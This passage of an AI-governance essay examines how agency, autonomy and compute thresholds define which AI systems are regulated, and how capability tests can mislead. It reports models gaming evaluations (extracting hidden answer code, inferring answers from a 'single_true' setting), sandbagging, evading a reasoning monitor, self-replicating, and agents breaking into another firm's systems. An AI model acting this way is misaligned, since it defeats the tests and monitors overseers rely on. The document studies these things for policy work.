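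Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. A device description gives a rule for responding to each input, while an agent description gives a goal that the system pursues fairly well. The observer works out how probable the observed behavior would be under each kind of description, averaged over many possible rules or goals. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule then gives

probability of "agent" = agent fit ÷ (agent fit + device fit)

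The method was tested on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. Described as a device, the triangle can react only to its last move and to what is in front of it. Described as an agent, it can have any one of the balloons as its goal. The scores below measure how badly each description fits, and each point of difference multiplies the odds in favor of the lower-scoring description by about 2.7.

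| Movement | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then another (observer assumes one fixed goal) | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| Same movement (observer allows changes of goal) | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The straight path gives odds of more than 900 to 1 in favor of "agent". But the triangle makes exactly the same moves in the third and fourth rows, and its classification changes from device to agent because the observer made a different assumption. Two testers could therefore both apply this method correctly and still disagree.

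The method also doesn't measure danger. AlphaGo's network is strongly agent-like but harmless. A simple computer worm that copies itself to every address on a list can do damage, even though it is easier to describe as a device than as an agent.

### Bottle caps and livers

Some AI safety researchers prefer to ask whether a system is an optimizer, meaning roughly that it pushes the world toward some outcome. Daniel Filan's post "Bottle Caps Aren't Optimizers" criticizes a common definition of optimization. Under that definition, as Filan summarizes it in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, a system optimizes for a goal if the goal is achieved to a greater degree than it would be if the system didn't exist or were randomly scrambled.

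A bottle cap meets this definition, because much more water stays in the bottle with the cap on. Orseau and colleagues' comparison can exclude the cap, since "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of it than anything about goals. Filan's other example, his liver, is harder to exclude. Without it he would die and earn no money, so his bank balance is much higher with it. A liver is also too complicated to have a simple mechanical description, but nobody thinks it is trying to increase his bank balance.

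The later post describes real optimizers that the same definition misses. It uses a type of thought experiment from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which somebody acts by choice but a hidden backup would have brought about the same result anyway. An AI version could have one agent taking over a company's servers and a second that will start the same job if the first stops. Removing the first agent makes no difference to the outcome, so under the definition it isn't optimizing for anything. The definition would also miss an agent that had made copies of itself, for the same reason.

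One possible fix is to base the definition on how the system works internally. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* quotes a 2019 definition by Hubinger and colleagues, under which an optimizer searches internally through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an explicit objective. This definition excludes bottle caps and livers. It includes a satnav, which searches for the quickest route, and may exclude AlphaGo's network, which plays at a high level even without a separate program to search ahead. The network might do some kind of search internally, but testers would have to find it, and methods for reading a model's internal activity are still unreliable.

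Another repair, which seems more useful for safety, is to measure optimization by how many obstacles a system can overcome. An ordinary cap keeps water in a bottle until someone unscrews it, but a superintelligent cap with robotic arms would keep the water in even if people tried hard to get it out. This makes optimization a matter of degree and comes close to measuring what people fear, which is a system that achieves its goals despite opposition.

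### Choosing a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no definition will settle these cases by itself. They start from a standard account in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these four conditions depends on a choice the observer has to make first.

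The boundary of a person using a stick could include the stick or leave it out. Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer includes in the analysis. Goals are the hardest to pin down, because any behavior fits some goal. An observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C has the goal of doing so, and that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A program with a fixed response to each input adapts if adapting means any change in output, but not if it means a change in how the program responds to a given input.

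Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, which may be too strong, since they also discuss Dennett's idea of choosing whichever description is most useful. Definitions of agency could still work if everyone used the same frame. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and speed limits work because everyone measures speed relative to the road.

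A drafter can specify in the criterion that "the system" means the model together with its scaffold and tools, and that adapting means finding a new way around an obstacle after the first way fails. Under this definition, an agent that loses access to one server and looks for another is adapting, while a thermostat that just keeps heating a room with an open window is not.

### Autonomous weapons

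Governments have spent more than a decade trying to define autonomous weapons, and their definitions have covered both too much and too little. The US Department of Defense's directive, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, covers a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A landmine arguably qualifies, because a soldier arms it and it later explodes under whoever steps on it. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which uses a similar definition, has described mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. A homing missile that finds its target after launch might also qualify.

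The Pentagon's directive handles these cases individually. It exempts mines by name and puts "fire and forget" missiles in a separate "semi-autonomous" class if an operator chose the targets. Listing exceptions is inelegant, but it works for trivial satisfiers that the drafter has already thought of. The directive can also be broad because it mainly requires an extra review by senior officials. A ban with the same wording might prohibit the automatic guns that have defended warships against missiles since the 1980s.

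British military doctrine, in a definition dating from 2011, required an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". No weapon could do that, so the government could truthfully say that it had no autonomous weapons, and this would have stayed true even if it had bought missiles that chose their own targets. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition differed from other countries' definitions and asked the government to change it, but the government refused. By 2024 the government had no official definition, and it told another Lords committee that it didn't plan to adopt one.

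The old British wording requires a system to understand higher-level intent. An AI assistant that plans a business trip from a one-line request now arguably does, while a drone that attacks anything shaped like a tank still doesn't. A criterion that nothing meets when it is written can later cover a lot of harmless software and still miss the simple weapons it should have covered from the start.

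China's 2018 position paper listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. Such a weapon is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills regardless of circumstances and targets, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any real weapon has all five. The nearest might be an old-fashioned landmine, which arguably has the first four but doesn't learn. An advanced drone that chose its own targets would fall outside the definition if its manufacturer added a stop button.

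In the same month, China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but under its own criteria the ban would have prohibited almost nothing. In 2022 China divided these weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones and kept much the same criteria for the unacceptable group.

International drafts have since moved back toward the broader approach. The text that a UN expert group was negotiating in 2025 describes a weapon that can identify or select a target and engage it without a human intervening in those tasks. Of the weapons that fit this description, the draft prohibits those that nobody could use lawfully and requires human control over the rest, so the definition determines only which weapons the rules apply to.

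These rules are still not binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a conference in Geneva agreed in November 2026 only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, but the conference works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia, which better wording would not have overcome.

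### Levels and profiles of autonomy

Because the boundary between agents and other systems is hard to draw, some researchers measure agency or autonomy by degree. One kind of scale is based on how much the user has to do. In 2025, Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed five levels for AI agents, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the top level, the user can only watch or switch the agent off.

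On a scale that ranks autonomy by how little a system involves a person, a script that backs up a computer every night belongs at or near the top, because it runs without anyone present. A powerful hacking agent that asks its user to approve each step ranks lower, even if the user is a criminal who approves everything. The level also depends on the agent's configuration, and in many products a user can change it with one setting. Such a scale can help a company decide how much supervision a product needs, but it is a poor measure of what a model can do.

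*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades systems on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. The four grades form an "agentic profile". The backup script would be high on autonomy and low on the rest. A landmine would be high on autonomy and, because it can kill, on efficacy, but very low on goal complexity and generality. A general-purpose agent with control of many computers could be high on all four.

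A profile is more informative than a single level because it separates the backup script from the general-purpose agent, but a threshold based on a profile can still cover the wrong systems. Requiring a high grade on every dimension excludes the landmine and most computer worms, while requiring only one high grade includes the backup script. For loss of control, the combination of efficacy, generality and autonomy seems most relevant. Autonomy hardly matters for misuse, because a malicious person can supply the goal and approve the steps.

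### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measures difficulty instead of independence. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes an average of their successful times. It then runs each model on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is

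chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and *k* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *k* is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the model has a one-in-three chance at a four-hour task and an 80% chance at a half-hour task.

The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people. It is often mistaken for the time an AI can work alone, but models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

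The time horizon is much better than the other scales at excluding simple programs. The backup script could run unattended for ten years and still have a horizon of about zero, because it can't do any of the test tasks. Solving a thousand one-hour math problems wouldn't give a program a thousand-hour horizon, since METR counts that as repeating a one-hour task.

A system can still get a misleadingly high score by cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust, and relied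 on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

The units are also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that, between about two and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A company that expects equal warning from each doubling could get less than it planned for.

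High reliability is harder still to measure. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero. METR also warns that forecasts of horizons lasting months or years depend on which tasks people have in mind.

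METR's tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have success criteria that a computer can check. A model's time horizon on these tasks is therefore a reasonable, if indirect, indicator of its ability to automate AI research or hacking. It is a weak indicator of biological weapons risk, because a model with a short horizon could still give a capable person the one piece of advice they needed.

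Task length leaves out some of the most important work, even in AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger set of tests that METR published in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) adds that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

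## How dangerous systems escape a definition

A company may never hear about dangerous systems that fall outside its criteria, so drafters have to look for them. A system can escape in five common ways. The criterion may cover the wrong unit, such as a model without its tools, or contain a qualifier that is too strong. It may rely on a proxy that no longer tracks the ability. Testers may fail to find the ability, or the duties may begin only after people have started using the system.

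### The wrong unit

Most AI rules treat the trained model as the thing to regulate. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, objects that much of what a system can do now comes from elsewhere, including its scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, got better at coding by rewriting its scaffold while the model's weights stayed the same. Retesting the model in its original scaffold would have shown no improvement.

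California legislators anticipated part of this problem. SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, also covered a copy of a regulated model "combined with other software", as Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) note in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. This provision would have helped only if the underlying model was already large enough to be regulated.

Several agents or accounts can also do together what none of them appears to do alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes harmful tasks that people split into innocent-looking pieces and send through different accounts. Academics demonstrated this before it turned up in real misuse. Every piece would pass a criterion applied to one account at a time.

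A third gap is distillation, or training a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs. The smaller model can inherit much of the stronger one's ability but legally count as a new, modest model. To prevent this, the European Commission's guidelines also count the computing power used for the original model, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

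A drafter could define the unit as "the model with the best scaffold its developer has, in as many copies as one customer could run," which testers could set up. Nobody could finish testing a broader unit that included any possible scaffold and any number of copies.

### One human approval

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organizations. The agent did 80% to 90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scouting a target to breaking in. A few of the attacks succeeded.

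A criterion limited to systems that carry out cyberattacks "without human intervention", or to "fully autonomous" ones, would have missed this case. The agent sometimes claimed to have found login details that didn't work, so people had to check its results. But a handful of approvals is little work for an attacker who would otherwise need a team.

Wording like Meta's "uniquely enable" causes a different problem. After one company releases a dangerous model, a second company could release an equally dangerous one and argue that it has no duties, because attackers could already use the first.

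Drafters favor absolute words like these because they exclude many trivial satisfiers. A numerical limit can also exclude them while letting fewer dangerous systems escape. For example, "with less than one hour of skilled human work per target" excludes an ordinary hacking tool that an expert has to operate all day, but would still cover an agent that asks for approval six times.

### What training compute measures

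The best-known proxy in AI law is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 uses the same number.

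A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10^24, just under the European line.

Compute was a reasonable stand-in when developers improved their models mainly by using more of it. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from a millionfold increase in pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

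A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found that about 20 models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and none was known to exceed 10^26. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, has since counted 33 disclosed models above 10^25. It estimated that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first to exceed 10^26, and projected that about 30 models would do so by the start of 2027.

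Many of these figures are rough because companies often don't publish how much compute they used. Where details are missing, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. For those models, the compute figure is inferred from the ability that compute is supposed to predict.

### Similar ability below the line

Suppose a certain level of ability once took 10^26 operations to reach, nearly all of them in pre-training. Three newer methods can reduce that number.

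The first is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards its successes. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning models trained this way need roughly a tenth of the pre-training to reach the same performance. In its example, a developer who spends $2 million on this later training can spend $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million.

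The second is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively estimates from patchy evidence that this reduces the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The example below assumes a factor of three.

The third is to let the model use more computing power on each task, for instance by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rule of thumb that amounts to

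effective compute = training compute × (increase in computing per task)^0.7

Ten times as much computing per task therefore has about the same effect as five times as much training.

| Method | Training compute for the same ability |
|---|---:|
| Pre-training with little else | 10^26 |
| With reinforcement learning | 10^25 |
| Also learning from a stronger model | 3 × 10^24 |
| Also using ten times the computing per task | 7 × 10^23 |

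The model started at the American threshold and ended at less than a tenth of the European one. That last figure is probably too low, because the savings overlap. Reinforcement learning, for example, helps teach a model to make good use of extra computing time. The savings also differ by task. But the first method alone brings the model down to the European threshold, and even a small further saving takes it below.

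Ord gives a more extreme example, in which a model trained with 10^24 operations gets 10,000 times as much computing per task and performs like one trained with 10^27 (his formula gives about 6 × 10^26). He adds that many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more computing doesn't help, though developers keep raising that plateau. Pistillo and Villalobos similarly estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much computing when running a model usually reduces the computing needed for training about a hundredfold.

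Real models have followed this pattern. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, such as coding and search, and Epoch AI thinks it very likely took less compute to train. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that nearly matched OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, while a speculative estimate for o1 is 4 × 10^25. If both estimates are right, o1 is above the European threshold and DeepSeek-R1 is below it.

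*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, which includes versions that people can run on their own machines and that may fall below the European compute threshold. The later Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across four rented computers in Palisade's experiment. Alibaba said that it trained the older Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text would take about 6 × 10^24 operations before any reinforcement learning. A model that can spread unaided between weakly defended machines may therefore well be exempt from a presumption meant for the most capable systems.

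Distillation preserves some abilities better than others. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 7 billion parameters, the small model scored 92.8% on a set of math problems, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 49.1% on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 71.5%. This is mixed news for anyone drafting a definition. Someone who wants one dangerous skill doesn't need the large model's other abilities, and Epoch AI thinks the savings can be much bigger for a narrow skill. But skills that depend on a lot of specialist knowledge, as much of biology does, may be hard to fit into a very small model.

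Specialized models can escape a definition without any of these methods. ESM3, which designs proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train, and *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it because of what it can do. ESM3 would have crossed the separate threshold of 10^23 operations that Biden's order set for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

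### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept all this, but reply that the thresholds were only meant to decide which models deserve a closer look. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) concludes that training compute shouldn't be used alone and may work best as an easy initial screen. Compute has practical advantages that capability tests lack. Developers can estimate it before training starts, the methods for calculating it are fairly settled, and data center operators may be able to check it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also describes compute as the common initial metric for finding models that need evaluation.

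Using the line as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that it covers harmless models, because a later test can clear them. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that dangerous models escape it, because a model below the line never gets the second test. The line therefore has to be set low enough that few dangerous models fall below it. This produces many false alarms, which are tolerable only if the next test takes few resources to run.

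The alternative is to correct the compute total. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning (further training on specialized data) once it exceeds 15% of the original training, and would adjust for a saving of up to tenfold when a developer builds on an existing model. With the full adjustment, a distilled model would meet the European threshold at 10^24. European guidance already counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The guidance may be hard to apply when the data came from a competitor's model, since the competitor is unlikely to reveal its compute.

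*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international treaties, four of which would ban training above a set amount of compute. The limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. One proposal adds a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for training after pre-training, which would cover heavy reinforcement learning on a small model.

The computing a model does while in use is the hardest kind to count toward a threshold. Ord explains that current thresholds separate models that could be dangerous from those that couldn't. If the total included computing during use, the same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. He suggests a lower threshold for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, but admits that this makes the rule more complicated and less clear-cut.

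### Tests that understate a model

A criterion based directly on capability avoids these problems, but it depends on testers finding the capability. In 2024 Meta published a set of cybersecurity tests on which language models did badly. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, then gave models better tools and more room to reason. On one group of tests, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.05 to a perfect 1.00. A policy based on the first result would have treated a fairly capable, publicly available model as nearly helpless.

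A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found in 2024 that some advanced models did worse on a test when they had reason to believe that a high score would have unwelcome consequences. This laboratory result on simple tasks doesn't show how often sandbagging affects real safety tests. But it means that a low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because a model can hide an ability it has but usually can't fake a working solution to a hard problem it has never seen.

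The wording of a criterion decides who benefits from this uncertainty. If duties begin when "evaluations show" a capability, a developer who tests badly, or barely tests, has none. If they begin when the developer "cannot rule out" the capability, poor testing leads to more duties. The second wording produces more false alarms, but these give the developer a reason to improve its tests. One such test is to train the model further in the dangerous skill and measure how capable it becomes. OpenAI did this before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, and Brundage and colleagues report that outside experts commented on drafts of the risk assessment.

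### Duties that begin at release

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that writes and improves algorithms, in May 2025. By then Google had been using a method AlphaEvolve found to schedule work in its data centers for more than a year. The agent had also found a faster way to do a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The public couldn't use AlphaEvolve when it was announced, so a law whose duties began at public release would not have applied to it.

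AlphaEvolve wasn't dangerous, but the kind of AI research automation that people fear would also take place inside a company, before any release. So would a model's sabotage of its developer's systems, or the theft of a model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to include systems that a company uses only internally. Ansari writes that the EU's AI Act applies to internal use, with narrow exceptions, but that nobody has worked out what its duties require there in practice.

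The earlier a duty starts, the less information its criterion can use. Bommasani and colleagues point out that developers can estimate compute before training, but can measure capability only once the model exists and its effects on society only after release. A duty to secure the weights during training therefore can't depend on a test score that arrives months later. It needs a forecast or a proxy, with the weaknesses already described, and a test of the finished model can later confirm or lift the duty.

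### Chips built to a number

Most of these escapes were probably accidental. Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's smaller training run to competition and lack of time, and DeepSeek had to economize because it had fewer chips than its American rivals. Neither explanation involves trying to stay below a regulatory threshold. American export controls, by contrast, clearly led companies to design chips to fit a numerical limit.

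In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that both scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks Nvidia was offering the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia later modified its stronger H100 in much the same way, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on the resulting H800s.

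The government closed this gap a year later by dropping the data-exchange condition. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the new rules' lower tier began. The H20 had about 15% of the H100's processing power, but its memory was faster. Memory speed often limits how fast a trained model can produce text, so the H20 was well suited to running reasoning models, which became much more important soon after the rule was written.

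Nvidia acted legally and openly. If the government had limited the right quantities, a chip just below the limits would have been acceptable to sell, which is the purpose of publishing limits. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, nevertheless warned in December 2023 that she would control any chip redesigned around a cut-off "the very next day". The government didn't require a license for the H20 until April 2025, and this time it cited the chip's memory and data-exchange speeds.

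It reversed that decision within months and agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. No technical definition could have prevented these later changes, because they were choices about trade.

Accidental and deliberate escapes need different fixes. Regular updates may be enough when a threshold has simply become outdated. But a company that designs its products to stay outside the threshold will do the same after an update, so the drafter needs either several measures that are hard to evade at once or an official with the power to extend the rule to a product that defeats its purpose.

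### Hiring tools in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 lets employers decide for themselves whether they are covered. The law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which the city's rules narrowed to three cases: the tool's score is the only factor, it counts for more than any other factor, or it overrides a conclusion based on other factors, including a human decision.

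An employer can therefore use a tool to score every applicant without being covered by the law if a recruiter gives at least as much weight to something else. Only the employer knows how much weight the recruiter gives each.

In a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Some of the other employers may have broken the law, but others may not use the tools it covers or may have decided that theirs didn't count. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these cases apart. Bommasani and colleagues cite the study as a warning against letting a regulated company be the only one to decide whether a rule applies to it.

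The city didn't find out much more. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

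## From the definition to a test result

Even if a criterion excludes every script, a script may still pass the test meant to measure it. A short program that contains the answer key would score 100% on a multiple-choice test of server administration, but it wouldn't meet a criterion that requires a system to keep itself running while its operators try to remove it.

Real models sometimes already know part of the answer to a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which the model had to turn a known flaw in a browser component into a working attack. Astra failed to exploit that flaw, but it remembered another published flaw in the same component and used that instead. In a biology test, models had to find which proteins in a list of five would bind to a target. The testers didn't tell them that each list had only one, but some early versions of the model worked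 it out from the name of a setting on the test computer, which included "single_true".

### What a flag is worth

Even a test without such leaks makes mistakes, so the chance that a flagged or cleared model is dangerous depends partly on how common dangerous models are among those tested. If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the harmless ones, it flags 90 dangerous models and 180 harmless ones. A flagged model then has a 90 in 270 chance of being dangerous, or about 33%. The test clears the other 10 dangerous models and 720 harmless ones, so a cleared model still has a 10 in 730 chance of being dangerous, or about 1.4%.

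This calculation is an example of Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how often dangerous and harmless models produce the same result. For a flag it is 90% ÷ 20% = 4.5. The odds of danger were 1 to 9 before the test, so after a flag they are 4.5 to 9, or 1 to 2.

If every system meets a criterion, such as "affects its environment", a perfect test of that criterion flags all dangerous models and all harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a positive result leaves the odds that a model is dangerous at 1 to 9. A criterion that no system meets, like the old British definition of an autonomous weapon, is equally uninformative.

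The same result also becomes less reassuring as models improve. If half of new models were dangerous instead of a tenth, a flagged model would have an 82% chance of being dangerous, and a cleared model would still have an 11% chance.

### No successes in 85 runs

GPT-5.1 never managed to replicate in the 85 Palisade runs that it didn't refuse. The rule of three estimates the highest success rate still reasonably compatible with no successes as 3 divided by the number of attempts, which here is 3 ÷ 85, or about 3.5%. A model with that success rate would fail 85 times in a row about 5% of the time, which is the usual cut-off. In 20 attempts, such a model would have a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once.

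Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 failed attempts, which may not be practical. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra needed 29 hours to break into a web browser. Three hundred runs of that length, one after another, would take almost a year.

The rule also applies only to the prompts and tools the testers used. OpenAI calls its results "a lower bound on potential capabilities", because better prompts, further training or longer runs might bring out more.

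A clean record would be even weaker evidence of safety if models hid their abilities. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid getting caught. A monitor that read the model's reasoning detected fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of those made by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it would hide its ability without being told to. But if half of all dangerous models successfully hid their abilities, the test in the example would flag only 45% of dangerous models, and a cleared model's chance of being dangerous would rise from 1.4% to 7%.

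### Ruling a capability in or out

To rule a capability out, testers need tasks so easy that any dangerous model would succeed at them. Failure is then good evidence that the model is safe, but success is only weak evidence that it is dangerous. To rule a capability in, they need tasks so hard that almost no harmless model could succeed. The table uses invented error rates and again assumes that one model in ten is dangerous.

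| Test | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Chance of danger if flagged | Chance of danger if cleared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original example | 90% | 20% | 33% | 1.4% |
| Easy quiz | 99% | 70% | 14% | 0.4% |
| Hard demonstration | 40% | 1% | 82% | 6% |

A low quiz score is good evidence that a model lacks the dangerous capability, but a high score is almost no evidence that the model has it. The reverse is true of the demonstration, where success is good evidence of the capability and failure is almost no evidence of its absence. A company that cites a failed demonstration as proof of safety is therefore making the same mistake as a critic who cites a high quiz score as proof of danger. Only a test that separated models with the capability from those without it almost perfectly could both confirm the capability and rule it out, so testers should choose which they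 want to do before they write the tasks.

The purpose also determines how to count refusals. OpenAI ran four tests of whether Astra could help a novice with a known biological threat. It reported each score twice, once unadjusted and once with refusals counted as successes.

| Biology test | Score | Refusals counted as successes | Warning level |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
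| Published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Counting refusals as successes moves the result of the hands-on test from below the warning level to above it. This gives a cautious upper limit, which a company needs to rule out a dangerous capability. It would be a bad way to prove that a model is dangerous, because a chatbot that refused every question would score 100%.

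### Which error costs more

Deciding whether a 33% chance of danger is enough to act on requires a comparison of costs. Safeguards are worth adding if

chance of danger × cost of a miss > chance of harmlessness × cost of a false alarm

In the original example, the odds are 1 to 2 if the test flags the model, so the developer should add safeguards if a miss is more than twice as bad as a false alarm. If the test clears the model, the odds are 1 to 72, so the developer should add safeguards only if a miss is more than 72 times as bad. The test can therefore change the decision only when a miss is between 2 and 72 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range, the developer wouldn't add safeguards even for a flagged model, and above it, the developer should add them without waiting for the result.

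The cost of a miss must account for the probability that the harm would happen. If a dangerous model without safeguards has a 5% chance of causing $20 billion in damage, a miss costs $1 billion on average. If unnecessary safeguards would cost $50 million, the ratio of the two costs is 20, and the developer should act on a flag.

False alarms can also be expensive for developers and delay their work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, though only after its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a security test. Because most of the harm from a missed dangerous capability falls on the public, developers will tend to favor waiting to act.

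### Thresholds stated as benchmark scores

A few companies have avoided vague words by putting a benchmark score into their policies. Magic, a small company that builds coding models, chose LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems labeled with their release dates so testers can pick ones published after a model was trained. According to the policy text that METR quotes, if a model scores above 50% at the end of training, Magic commits to adding a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to the policy. If the tests aren't ready by then, Magic will stop developing the model until they are.

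Other companies' models soon passed Magic's threshold. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that R1 scored 65.9%, and that a distilled model with only 14 billion parameters, which can run on a good home computer, scored 53.1%. This is tolerable because reaching the threshold only triggers more testing. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* template uses scores the same way, so that developers well behind the leaders can rely on inexpensive tests until their models catch up.

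Magic seems to have kept the policy. Superfresh AI, a website that reviews AI products, found it still linked from Magic's homepage in June 2026. But Superfresh AI notes that Magic's own model has had few independent tests, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the model has passed 50%.

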